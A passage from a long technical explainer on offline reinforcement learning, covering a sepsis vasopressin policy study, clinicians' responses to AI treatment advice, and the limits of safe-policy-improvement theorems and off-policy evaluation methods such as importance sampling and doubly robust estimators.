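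Researchers trained a policy for deciding when to start vasopressin on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 more from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. In the other hospitals, doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of patients. The policy would have started it in 87%, putting 5,698 more people on the drug. A policy can therefore change practice a great deal even when it makes only one narrow decision.

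The policy's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the smaller test on 628 Californian patients, the interval ran from −48 to 129, which was too wide to show whether the policy or the doctors had the higher reward. When a doctor's decision in a given hour matched the policy, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower.

The evidence for the policy comes from many more hospitals than its training data did, and two checks designed to expose hidden bias found none. But doctors who agreed with the policy may have been treating different patients, or treating them better in other ways. The records didn't include the source of the infection, for example. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could fully explain the association if it raised both agreement with the policy and mortality by a little over 45%.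 The association also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. A hospital would not want its patients' treatment to depend on such analytical choices.

The study also reports fewer patients needing kidney replacement therapy and no change in mechanical ventilation. None of these results gives an upper bound on how often the extra vasopressin would injure a patient.

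Kalimouttou and colleagues say they did not test the policy prospectively and that bedside use requires randomised trials. The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* draws on another observational study from 2025 and argues that the severity of the shock matters more than any time limit for starting the drug.

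The researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, but the published survival figures all come from patients whose doctors had never seen the policy. The same is true of the figures for newer methods that build safety limits into the treatment problem. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 78% reduction in mortality estimates relative to doctors' decisions, calculated from past records.

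### Can doctors catch the bad recommendations?

All these systems are supposed to advise doctors, who can ignore them. This is a serious argument against requiring a certificate for the policy itself. An experiment published in October 2026 gives some idea of how much protection doctors provide.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a system that does not rely on reinforcement learning but compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated mortality. They evaluated it with the same kind of importance sampling as the sepsis studies above. Over 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions. Among patients for whom the viable treatments varied widely, they scored 1.43 points lower. That deficit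 could be due to chance, but the system performed significantly worse for these patients than for all others. The overall average hid doubtful advice in complex cases, where doctors say they would most like help.

Next, 228 critical-care physicians made decisions about complex cases on paper. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Always following the system's single recommendation would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, so they corrected much of the bad advice. Physicians without any advice did so 47.1% of the time, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

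This is encouraging, but the physicians didn't simply filter out the system's errors. They picked its exact recommendation in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The way the system presented its advice also mattered. Physicians who saw only a list of options to avoid chose optimally just 42.9% of the time. The experiment involved no treatment of real patients, so it measured the quality of decisions, not the frequency of harm.

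### Driving from logged data

Companies could train a driving policy on logs of human driving, but testing it on public roads would endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part.

The main harm is a collision, but somebody has to decide what counts as one. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a setting where every recorded step has a cost as well as a reward, and the designer limits the expected total cost. A designer might count only physical contact, or might include near misses and leaving the lane. If only contact counts, a car that regularly forces others to brake hard could have a perfect record.

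Koirala and colleagues report good results on benchmark driving scenarios, not real roads. Their method learns from a dataset of both safe and unsafe trajectories, with the costs already labelled. Researchers can produce as many crashes as they need in a simulator, but a log from careful human drivers will contain very few, and an engineer who wants labels for near misses will have to create them.

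A driving log also reflects how other people responded to the recorded car. If the recorded drivers always gave way at a certain junction, the log does not show how other drivers react when a car there fails to give way. The estimated value of a policy that does not give way there is then a guess about an action nobody took, as with the delivery robot at the kerb, but it also depends on a guess about how other people would react.

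### Robots that share a warehouse

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse where several robots carry packages from the shelves to the loading area. The operator controls only one of them, perhaps because the others run proprietary software. Some of the other robots slow down to avoid crashes, and some drive fast to meet a throughput target. The operator's robot should move quickly around the robots that slow down and more carefully around those that drive fast.

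The harms are crashes and deadlocks, in which robots block each other's way. The user defines these harms with a function that assigns a penalty to each undesirable event, much as a medical researcher might specify low blood sugar as a harm for an insulin pump. Trial runs are risky because a bad policy can damage someone else's machines, stop the whole warehouse, or hurt workers.

An average over the log can be badly misleading in this situation. Suppose a fast policy crashes once in 10,000 runs near cautious robots and once in 100 runs near reckless ones. If 95% of the logged runs involved cautious neighbours, its average crash rate is:

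0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

This is about 6 crashes per 10,000 runs. If the warehouse replaces the cautious robots with reckless ones, the rate rises to 100 per 10,000, almost 17 times as high, even though our robot's policy hasn't changed.

Zorzi and colleagues propose an algorithm that tests candidate policies to give a statistical guarantee against such harms, and it may return no policy at all. The guarantee assumes that after deployment the other robots keep following the rules they followed during data collection, and don't adapt them to our robot's new policy. A software update could break this assumption. So could people, who may start walking in front of a robot once they learn that it always stops. The warehouse is an illustration, and Zorzi and colleagues tested their algorithm on standard teamwork problems, not in a working warehouse.

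### Running a controller without a certificate

A learned controller can also run safely without any statistical guarantee, for example in a data centre's cooling system or a power plant's boiler. Engineers define the harms, such as overheating or an outage, and trial runs are risky because a mistake can interrupt service or damage equipment. But many dangerous changes show up on instruments before they cause damage. Engineers can restrict every command to a permitted range, an operator can watch the readings, and a conventional controller can take over when a reading goes out of bounds. If these protections work, a bad policy might only raise the electricity bill.

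Suppose a plant runs an offline-trained controller for a year without an incident. If we treat the days as independent, the calculation for deliveries without a crash gives a 95% upper bound of 0.8% on the daily chance of an incident. A year without incidents is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about three a year.

This bound applies to the learned policy together with its limits, operators and fallback controller. If the conventional controller had to step in 40 times, nobody knows what the learned policy would have done next. The company could reasonably keep running the whole system at that plant, but a year of clean records there would give it much less reason to trust the same policy at another plant with looser limits or fewer staff.

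Hospitals can copy only some of these protections. A monitor can sound an alarm when blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg, and a doctor can overrule the policy. But the AI Clinician optimised survival at 90 days, and that outcome is known far too late for a fallback to help. And when a patient dies, doctors often can't tell whether a different dose would have saved them.

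## What do the theorems of offline reinforcement learning promise?

The AI Clinician's lower bounds came from resampling patients, not from a theorem. Offline reinforcement learning does have theorems that give guarantees for finite datasets, and several have exactly the form Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ. But in these theorems g is the shortfall in expected return relative to either the best possible policy or the behaviour policy.

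### Pessimism with lower confidence bounds

A *lower confidence bound* is an estimate minus an error margin that shrinks as records accumulate. Suppose the delivery robot is at a crossing, and the margin for each action is 10/√n, where n is the number of times the operators took that action there. Waiting has an estimated value of 6 from 400 records, creeping has 5 from 100 records, and full speed has 9 from a single record. The lower bounds are 5.5, 4 and −1. A pessimistic algorithm therefore waits, while ordinary Q-learning would choose full speed.

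Chi and colleagues present an algorithm built on this idea, VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds). They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

1. Count how often each action led from each state to each next state, and turn the counts into probabilities.
2. Set Q(s, a) to 0 everywhere.
3. For each state and action, add the reward to γ times the average estimated value of the next state. Subtract a penalty for thin data, and replace any negative result with 0.
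4. Repeat step 3 until the numbers settle. The policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

The penalty is severe. It contains a constant, for which Chi and colleagues give 144 as an example. With that value and a dataset of 100,000 records, and with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, any action with fewer than about 5,000 records in a state gets the largest possible penalty, and its estimated value is 0.

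The theorem about this algorithm goes as follows. Let γ be at least ½, let δ lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be any accepted shortfall up to 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that the N records are independent draws, that the constant in the penalty is large enough, and that the algorithm runs for at least log(N/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) iterations. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the returned policy π̂ satisfies

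J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε

where π\* is the best policy, provided that

N ≥ c₁ · |S| · C\* · log( N|S| / ((1 − γ)δ) ) / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

Each term has a practical meaning:

- |S| is the number of states. Twice as many states require about twice as many records.
- (1 − γ)³ reflects how far ahead the policy has to look. Its inverse is 8,000 for γ = 0.95 and 1,000,000 for γ = 0.99.
- ε² makes precision expensive, because halving the accepted shortfall quadruples the records.
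- The failure probability δ appears only inside the logarithm, so it costs little. Going from 0.05 to 0.001 adds about 4 to the logarithm.
- c₁ is "some large enough numerical constant" with no stated value, so the company can't calculate N from the theorem.
- C\* measures coverage.

C\* is the *single-policy concentrability coefficient*. It compares the share of time the best policy would spend on each action in each state (with later steps discounted) with the share of the records that show that action in that state. C\* is the largest ratio of the first share to the second. If the best policy would spend 2% of its time creeping at a certain crossing, and 0.1% of the records show that, C\* is at least 20. If no operator could have produced such a record, C\* is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

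This condition improves on older ones, which required the data to cover every policy, because the data only have to cover the places where one good policy would go. Chi and colleagues also give a matching lower bound, which shows that a better algorithm can't remove the need for data. If N is below the order of |S|C\*/((1 − γ)³ε²), any algorithm will miss the target with probability at least 1/8 on one of two constructed problems.

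But the company can't calculate its C\*, because the numerator depends on the best policy, which the company is still looking for. The assumption of independent records also fails for a log of deliveries, where each state depends on the one before.

Pessimism can also reject a good action despite plenty of data on it. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where one action leads to many states, all with good outcomes but each rarely visited. The records together show that the action is good, but an algorithm that penalises each rare state separately will still avoid it.

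### The lower bound of Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning has no explicit count of records. Its lower bound comes from the α penalty, and the mechanism is easiest to see when there are few enough states and actions to keep every estimate in a table. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives the update exactly:

new Q(s, a) = target − α · ( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 )

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and π_β(a|s) is the probability that the operators take it. Suppose the operators waited half the time at a crossing and crept the other half, while the current policy waits 90% of the time. The update lowers the estimate for waiting by 0.8α and raises the estimate for creeping by the same amount. Averaged over the current policy's choices, the estimate falls by 0.9 × 0.8α − 0.1 × 0.8α = 0.64α. This average change is never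 positive, whatever the two policies are.

*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) restates the resulting guarantee that, for every state in the dataset, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The bound applies to the state's value under the policy, so an estimate for a single action can still be too high, as the one for creeping might be.

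The penalty also has to outweigh the errors that come from having limited data. If chance has pushed the estimates up by more than 0.64α, the bound can fail. That is why theorems of this kind begin with "for sufficiently large α". Chen and colleagues write the condition out for a related algorithm of their own, which penalises unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions. In words, α must be at least

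(average sampling error) / (average excess of the penalised states over the recorded ones)

The sampling error for each state-action pair is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records of that pair, and the user would have to know the constant of proportionality. For pairs with no records, Chen and colleagues substitute "a large yet finite value". The required α can become very large, because the denominator in its formula shrinks to zero as the penalised states become more like the recorded ones.

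In their experiments, Chen and colleagues adjust α automatically to keep the difference between two value estimates near a preset budget. This is a sensible way to train a network, but it doesn't test whether α meets the condition. The exact update above also assumes that the values are stored in a table, whereas updating a neural network changes the estimates for many states at once.

Making α very large isn't a safe default either. Sharma and colleagues construct a problem in which eight of the ten actions are very bad, one is the best, and one is mediocre but common in the data. Conservative Q-Learning picks the common action when the penalty is strong and the bad ones when it is weak.

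If the lower bound holds, it is useful because it gives the company a figure that the true expected return should reach. But a correct lower bound for the corner-cutting policy B might be 10.5, even though B crashes on 3% of its runs.

### Robust policy improvement in ATAC

Both methods depend on setting a penalty correctly. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces ATAC, an algorithm whose main guarantee holds for every setting of its pessimism parameter β.

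ATAC trains a policy (the actor) against a value function f (the critic). For any policy π, let

L(π, f) = mean over recorded states of [ f(s, action of π) − f(s, recorded action) ]

L(π, f) is how much better the policy π looks than the operators, according to the value function f. The critic is trained to minimise L(π, f) + β · (inconsistency of f with the recorded rewards and transitions), so it learns an f that makes π look bad compared with the operators. A larger β keeps f closer to the data. The actor is trained to find the policy with the highest L under this unfavourable f. Cheng and colleagues call this *relative pessimism*.

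They prove that the resulting policy has an expected return at least as high as the behaviour policy's. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the critic can represent the true Q function of π. This function is perfectly consistent with the environment, so its inconsistency is 0, and its L equals (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_β)), the true improvement times a constant.
2. The critic ends up with the function that has the lowest total. Inconsistency is never negative, so the critic's L can't be higher than the L of the true Q function. L is therefore a lower bound on the true improvement, up to that constant.
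3. If π is the behaviour policy itself, L is 0 for every f. The actor has the option of choosing the behaviour policy, so the highest L is at least 0, and so is the true improvement.

This result holds whatever the value of β. Cheng and colleagues call it *robust policy improvement* and contrast it with absolute pessimism, where improvement over the operators depends on choosing the parameter well. At β = 0, ATAC ignores the rewards and resembles imitation. An engineer could start there and raise β gradually. In one of their benchmark tests, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10.

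The short proof assumes unlimited data, an exact solution of the contest between actor and critic, a policy class that includes the behaviour policy, and a critic class that contains the true Q function of *every* policy the actor might choose. Cheng and colleagues allow for approximation errors in their fuller analysis, but an engineer can't measure how well a network could represent unknown Q functions.

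The theoretical version of ATAC also shows how little a bound on the average return can constrain individual episodes. It keeps all K policies from its K rounds of training and draws one at random for each episode. The policy from the first round picks actions uniformly at random. With K = 1,000, a robot moving at random would make about 20 of the company's 20,000 yearly deliveries, but the average return would hardly change.

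### Safe policy improvement and SPIBB

ATAC's comparison with the operators is natural for a company that already has a working system. *Safe policy improvement* turns it into a statistical guarantee with a slack ζ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy must satisfy

J(π) ≥ J(π_β) − ζ

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) considers all models of the environment that are compatible with the data. It scores each policy by its improvement over the behaviour policy in the model where that improvement is smallest, then picks the policy with the highest score. The behaviour policy itself scores zero, so the chosen policy never scores below zero. Finding this policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

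Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simpler algorithm, SPIBB, which imitates the behaviour policy wherever data are scarce:

1. Count how often each state–action pair appears in the dataset.
2. Choose a threshold m, and mark every pair with fewer than m records as rare.
3. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the records.
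4. In each state, give every rare action the same probability that the behaviour policy gives it.
5. Put all the remaining probability on the common action with the highest estimated value.
6. Recompute the values under the new policy, and repeat steps 5 and 6 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a crossing appears 100 times in the log. The operators waited 60 times, crept 30 times and drove at full speed 10 times, in line with their usual habits. With m = 20, full speed counts as rare, so the new policy keeps it at 10%. If creeping has a slightly higher estimated value than waiting, the new policy creeps the other 90% of the time.

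In this example, SPIBB preserves the operators' most dangerous habit exactly. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it could stop choosing full speed if the estimated value were low. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but their safety proof doesn't cover it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one, but its guarantee relies on an assumption that rarely holds, according to *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023).

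SPIBB also requires the behaviour policy as an input, and no hospital has a written record of the policy its doctors follow. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for when the engineer estimates that policy from the data. Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB's worst results were considerably worse with an estimated policy.

### How many records does the bound need?

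The theorem of Laroche and colleagues gives the slack as

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √( (2/m) · log( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated improvement)

V bounds the size of any return, and |A| is the number of actions. The estimated improvement is the new policy's advantage over the behaviour policy in the model fitted to the data. The factor 2^|S| allows for the worst case, in which any action might lead to any state.

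Take a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and V = 1, and ask for ζ = 0.1 with δ = 0.05. Before the data come in, the estimated improvement is unknown, so set it to zero. The logarithm is then 25.6, and solving for m gives

m = 32 × 25.6 / (0.1² × 0.05²) ≈ 32.8 million

This many records are needed for *each* state–action pair where the new policy may depart from the old one. If each of the company's 20,000 deliveries a year passed a certain crossing once, and the operators always took the same action there, collecting enough records of that one action would take about 1,640 years.

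These numbers match the size of the grid world that Laroche and colleagues used, a 5 × 5 board where a robot has to reach the opposite corner. The behaviour policy had an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, so a slack of 0.1 is half of the possible gain. Their main experiments used thresholds between 5 and 20, and none of their thresholds came near 32.8 million. At m = 20, the first term of the formula is 128, while no return in the grid world can exceed 1. Even bringing that term down to 1 takes about 328,000 records per pair.

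The experiments are still good evidence that the method works on small problems. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets, trained a policy on each, and examined the worst 1% of the results. This measures the effect of chance in the data, which a comparison of random seeds does not. Unprotected learning improved on the behaviour policy on average but fairly often produced terrible policies, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB stayed close to or above the behaviour policy in nearly all settings, falling slightly short with low thresholds and datasets of 10 episodes. But nobody can generate 100,000 datasets for a real delivery robot and test the policies trained on them.

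Later work has reduced the amount of data required. Wienhöft and colleagues break each transition into a chain of yes-or-no questions, asking whether the robot reached state 1, then, if not, whether it reached state 2, and so on. A distribution over two outcomes is easier to estimate than one over 25. This replaces 2^|S| in the logarithm with a term that grows much more slowly, without changing the algorithm. They report a tenfold reduction for around 100 states, although their formulas give a factor of just under 5. They tighten the bound further by using the exact distribution for two outcomes instead of a general inequality.

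Sharma and colleagues also change the algorithm, so that it departs from the behaviour policy only in states where an action has at least m records and looks better than what the operators usually did. Elsewhere it leaves the decision to the operators. The bound depends on the number of state-action pairs with at least m records, rather than the total number of states and actions.

| Bound | Pairs that need this many records | Records per pair |
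|---|---|---|
| Older bound, as given by Laroche and colleagues | All | 8.2 million |
| SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues | Those where the policy may change | 32.8 million |
| Yes-or-no questions, Wienhöft and colleagues | Those where the policy may change | 18.3 million |
| Exact two-outcome version, Wienhöft and colleagues | Those where the policy may change | About 13 million |
| Sharma and colleagues, if all 100 pairs qualify | Those where the policy may change | 0.3 million |

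The last figure is about a hundredth of SPIBB's, but reaching it at the busy crossing would still take 15 years. Wienhöft and colleagues call their requirements infeasible in practice, and like Laroche and colleagues they treat the threshold as a setting to tune. Sharma and colleagues used a threshold of 50 on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Their policy left more than 95% of decisions to the doctors, which makes it easy for a doctor to review. But in the small example above, a threshold of 50 would give a slack of 7.8 on returns of at most 1.

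Problems with a known structure need less data. If some parts of the state evolve independently of others, as battery charge and pedestrian traffic might, an algorithm can learn them separately. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (2019) gives a bound that grows with the number of parameters needed to describe the problem this way, rather than the number of states, and reports needing up to ten times less data in experiments.

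The figures are much worse for the AI Clinician, which has 750 states, 25 actions and a γ of 0.99. With δ = 0.05 and a slack of 2 points of return (about one percentage point of mortality, ignoring discounting), the yes-or-no bound of Wienhöft and colleagues would require about 20 billion records per state–action pair. But the 17,083 Boston admissions contain at most 307,494 four-hour blocks in total.

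### An improvement that crashes more often

Suppose the company could collect all these records, and its operators drove like the slow policy A, which never crashes. Policy B, which cuts corners, would then qualify as a safe policy improvement even with no slack, because it earns more on average. It would qualify even though crashes would rise from zero to about 600 a year. With a slack of 1 point, B would still qualify if it crashed on up to about 9.4% of its runs.

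More data can't correct this, because B's true expected return is higher than A's. Theorems that compare the learned policy with the best policy can exclude the safer choice. If B is the best available policy and the company has enough data for ε = 0.5, the guarantee rules out A with high probability, because A's expected return is 1.04 below B's.

"Safe" in safe policy improvement refers to the risk that limited data will lead to a policy with a lower average return. Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning an overloaded term and say that they address only uncertainty about the environment's parameters. Avoiding a lower return is a reasonable goal when the return captures everything the user cares about. If the reward were −1 for each crash, the same theorems would limit how far the expected (discounted) number of crashes could exceed the operators'. The AI Clinician's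 reward is close to this, with deaths in place of crashes. But a robot rewarded only for avoiding crashes has no incentive to leave the depot, so a company that also wants its parcels delivered needs a separate bound on crashes.

### When pessimism keeps a policy safe anyway

Li and colleagues trained policies on wrong rewards, and their results suggest that pessimism may protect against harm, even though the theorems above concern only return. They explain these results with a theorem that includes a statement about safety.

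They show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem: collect as much reward as possible while staying within the *support* of the data, meaning the states and actions that the data collection could have produced. The result covers VI-LCB and ATAC, among others. Subject to some technical conditions, the returned policy π̂ satisfies

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · Pr( π̂ has left the support by step t ) ≤ O(ι)

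The sum runs over all time steps, and ι is a small number that shrinks towards zero with more pessimism and more data. The rewards in the dataset can be wrong. If every state in the support is safe, this limits how often the policy reaches unsafe states, which is much closer to what the delivery company wants than a bound on the average return.

A policy must look ahead to stay within the support of the data, and imitation alone doesn't achieve this. Li and colleagues built a small grid world with a key for the robot to reach and lava for it to avoid. They ended each recording if the robot touched the lava. A policy that imitated the data failed, but a pessimistic algorithm reached the key even with zero, random or reversed rewards. It did so because it assigned the lowest value to anything after the end of a recording, and the longest recordings ended at the key.

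How people record failures therefore affects whether a pessimistic algorithm has a reason to avoid them. It has one if the company ends each log at a crash, but it loses that reason if an operator sets the robot upright and the log continues.

To get a good policy from wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also need what they call a positive data bias. Roughly, any policy that stays within the support and does well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. For safety alone, the support has to contain only safe states, and this is a demanding condition:

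- The support belongs to the process that produced the data, not to the log itself. If B makes 100 deliveries without a crash, crashes are still in the support, because B could have produced them.
- A state counts as inside the support however rare it is. The theorem doesn't stop a new policy from visiting a dangerous state much more often than the operators did.
- The discounting makes late failures nearly invisible. With γ = 0.95, a policy that leaves the support on every run, but only at step 100, contributes just 0.6% to the sum.

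The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it gives the company no number of crashes per thousand deliveries.

VI-LCB's coverage condition requires data that include everything the best policy would do, and a broader log is more likely to meet it. But Li and colleagues find that broader data can also make an algorithm more sensitive to wrong rewards, because more policies, including bad ones, can then stay within the support. They suggest collecting deliberately biased data that contain only desirable behaviour. A company could do this with careful drivers on selected routes, but a hospital can't do it with sepsis records. Those records include deaths and long periods of low blood pressure, so a policy could leave a patient's blood pressure low while staying within the support.

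## Can a finished policy be checked from recorded data?

A company that can't gather the data those theorems require can still test a particular policy. It sets aside some of its records before training and later uses them to estimate how the finished policy would perform. This method, called off-policy evaluation, works the same way whichever algorithm produced the policy. It can also estimate how often a harm would occur. If an analyst scores each delivery as 1 when it ended in a crash and 0 when it didn't, the expected score is the crash rate.

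The difficulty is that the records show what happened when the operators drove, and the new policy would often have acted differently.

### Reweighting the recorded episodes

*Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each recorded episode a weight. The probability of an episode depends on how likely the policy was to take each action, and on how likely the environment was to respond as it did. The environment's part is the same for both policies, so it cancels when we divide the episode's probability under the new policy π by its probability under the behaviour policy π_β. For an episode of H steps, this leaves

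w = [ π(a₁|s₁) / π_β(a₁|s₁) ] × … × [ π(a_H|s_H) / π_β(a_H|s_H) ]

The estimated expected return is the average of w × return over all recorded episodes. Suppose the operators creep at a crossing 30% of the time and wait 70% of the time, while the new policy creeps 90% of the time. That crossing contributes a factor of 0.9/0.3 = 3 to w for a delivery where the operators crept, and 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, for one where they waited. The estimate uses only these probabilities and the recorded returns, so it doesn't require a model of how pedestrians behave.

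The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many possible datasets, if three conditions hold. The analyst must know the operators' true probabilities. The operators must have had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take, as *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) explains. Finally, the new policy must not depend on the episodes used to test it, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) explains.

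If the new policy drives at full speed past the kerb but the operators never did, the log contains no such episodes. The estimated return is then too low on average, as long as no return is negative. Thomas and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the return remains valid in this case. But underestimating a crash rate makes the policy look safer than it is. The company can avoid this by computing a lower bound on the share of deliveries without a crash and subtracting it from 1.

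### Ten deliveries out of ten thousand

Suppose the robot has two actions in every state, the operators pick each with probability 0.5, and every delivery lasts 10 steps. The new policy is deterministic, so it always picks the same action in the same state. If a recorded action differs from the policy's choice at any step, the factor for that step is 0, and so is the weight of the whole delivery. Each matching step has a factor of 1/0.5 = 2, so a delivery that matches at all 10 steps has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The chance of such a delivery is 1 in 1,024, so only about 10 deliveries in a log of 10,000 will have a nonzero weight.

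With 20 steps, the weight of a match is 1,048,576, and the log has about a 1% chance of containing even one.

Suppose the new policy, like policy B, would crash on 3% of its deliveries. In the 10-step case, each matching delivery with a crash adds 1,024/10,000, or 10.2 percentage points, to the estimated crash rate. The log has a 75% chance of containing no such delivery, in which case the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is at least 10.2%. It is unbiased because it averages exactly 3% over many logs, but no single log can produce a figure near 3%.

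The matching deliveries are a fair sample of what the new policy would do, so we can apply the earlier calculation for crash-free records to them. Ten matches without a crash give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the crash rate. To lower that bound to one in a thousand, the company would need 2,995 crash-free matches, which would take about 3.1 million recorded deliveries.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. In the example, this gives the plain average over the matching deliveries, so it no longer matters whether 7 or 13 deliveries match. But the method is biased in small datasets. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) note that with one recorded episode the weight cancels out, leaving an estimate of the *behaviour* policy's return. The estimate moves towards the new policy's return as the log grows.

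Analysts often report the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 10 in the example. In real studies it can be far smaller than the number of patients. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used data from 44,894 patients to evaluate policies for choosing drugs after a stroke. The effective sample size was only about 94 patients (0.21%), even though each episode had only two decisions. Doctors chose the most common of the six treatments 35 times as often as the rarest.

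More of the recorded data is useful when the new policy resembles the old one, but long episodes still leave little usable data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares seven estimators on a simulated family-support problem, where each decision is whether to make an extra visit. The old and new policies are most alike in the state where one visits 20% of the time and the other 10%. Even if every decision were made in that state, each would multiply the average squared weight by 1.0625. Over 64 steps, the longest horizon in the simulation, the average squared weight is therefore at least 48, so 500 recorded episodes are at most about as informative as 10 episodes collected under the new policy.

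*Per-decision importance sampling* saves some of the data. A reward at step 3 can't depend on what the robot does at step 8, so its weight only needs the factors up to step 3. Writing w_t for the product of the first t factors, each episode contributes

w₁r₁ + γw₂r₂ + γ²w₃r₃ + …

This version is unbiased under the same conditions. In the example, about 5,000 deliveries count towards the first reward, 313 towards the fifth and 10 towards the tenth. It helps with a penalty of 1 point per step, but not with an outcome that comes at the end, such as a patient's survival. Jiang and Li warn that even this version's variance typically grows exponentially with episode length.

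### Models, and a correction for their errors

A *model-based* estimate avoids these weights. The analyst fits rewards and transition probabilities to the records, then calculates the new policy's return in the fitted model. *Fitted Q evaluation* estimates the Q function directly. It uses the Q-learning loop, but computes the target from the action the new policy would take instead of the maximum over all actions. This stops the loop from favoring actions with overestimated values, but the network still has to extrapolate when the new policy takes actions that aren't in the records.

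Rhee compared fitted Q evaluation with the learning algorithms' own value estimates over about 450 training runs. The algorithms' estimates of the gain over doctors were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. Rhee also cites a study by Tang and Wiens (2021) in which fitted Q evaluation ranked policies almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 is perfect). Ranking by the algorithms' own values gave a correlation below 0.3.

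Model-based estimates use every record, so they vary much less from one dataset to the next. They have little bias if the states fit in a table and every relevant action appears often enough. Otherwise, according to Hanna and colleagues, bias has two sources. The analyst has to make assumptions about any action missing from the log. And if the chosen family of models doesn't include the real environment, the estimate converges to a wrong value, however many records there are. Jiang and Li add that analysts generally can't measure this bias from the data.

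The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses importance sampling only to correct the model's errors. It works backwards from the end of each recorded episode:

estimate from step t = V̂(s) + ρ · ( r + γ · estimate from step t + 1 − Q̂(s, a) )

Here Q̂ is the model's estimate for the recorded action, V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's choices, and ρ is the factor π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) for this single step.

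Suppose the operators waited half the time at one crossing and crept the other half, and a new policy always creeps. Creeping earns a reward of 4, but the model predicts 5. If the operators waited, ρ is 0 and the estimate is the model's 5. If they crept, ρ is 2 and the estimate is 5 + 2 × (4 − 5) = 3. The average is 4, which is correct. Importance sampling also averages 4, but its estimates vary more because they are 0 and 8 instead of 5 and 3.

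The doubly robust estimator is unbiased under the same conditions as importance sampling, even with a bad model, provided the model is fitted to separate data. It is called doubly robust because, when the analyst must also estimate the operators' action probabilities, the bias vanishes with enough data if either the model for those probabilities or the original model has the right form.

Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of every unbiased estimator for the case where the analyst assumes as little as possible and treats each different history as a different state. In the 10-step example, if chance alone decides at the end of each delivery whether the robot crashes, with a probability of 3%, their formula gives a standard error of at least 5.46 percentage points for 10,000 deliveries. Plain importance sampling has a standard error of 5.54 percentage points, so even a perfect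 model would barely reduce the error.

To do much better, the analyst has to assume more. If the robot's future at a crossing doesn't depend on how it got there, the analyst can combine records from different deliveries, weighting each record by the *occupancy ratio*. This is how often the new policy would visit a state and take an action there, divided by how often the records show it. In the two-action example, this ratio never exceeds 2 if the robot's choices don't affect which crossings come next. But the analyst has to estimate the ratios, which introduces its own bias, as Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*.

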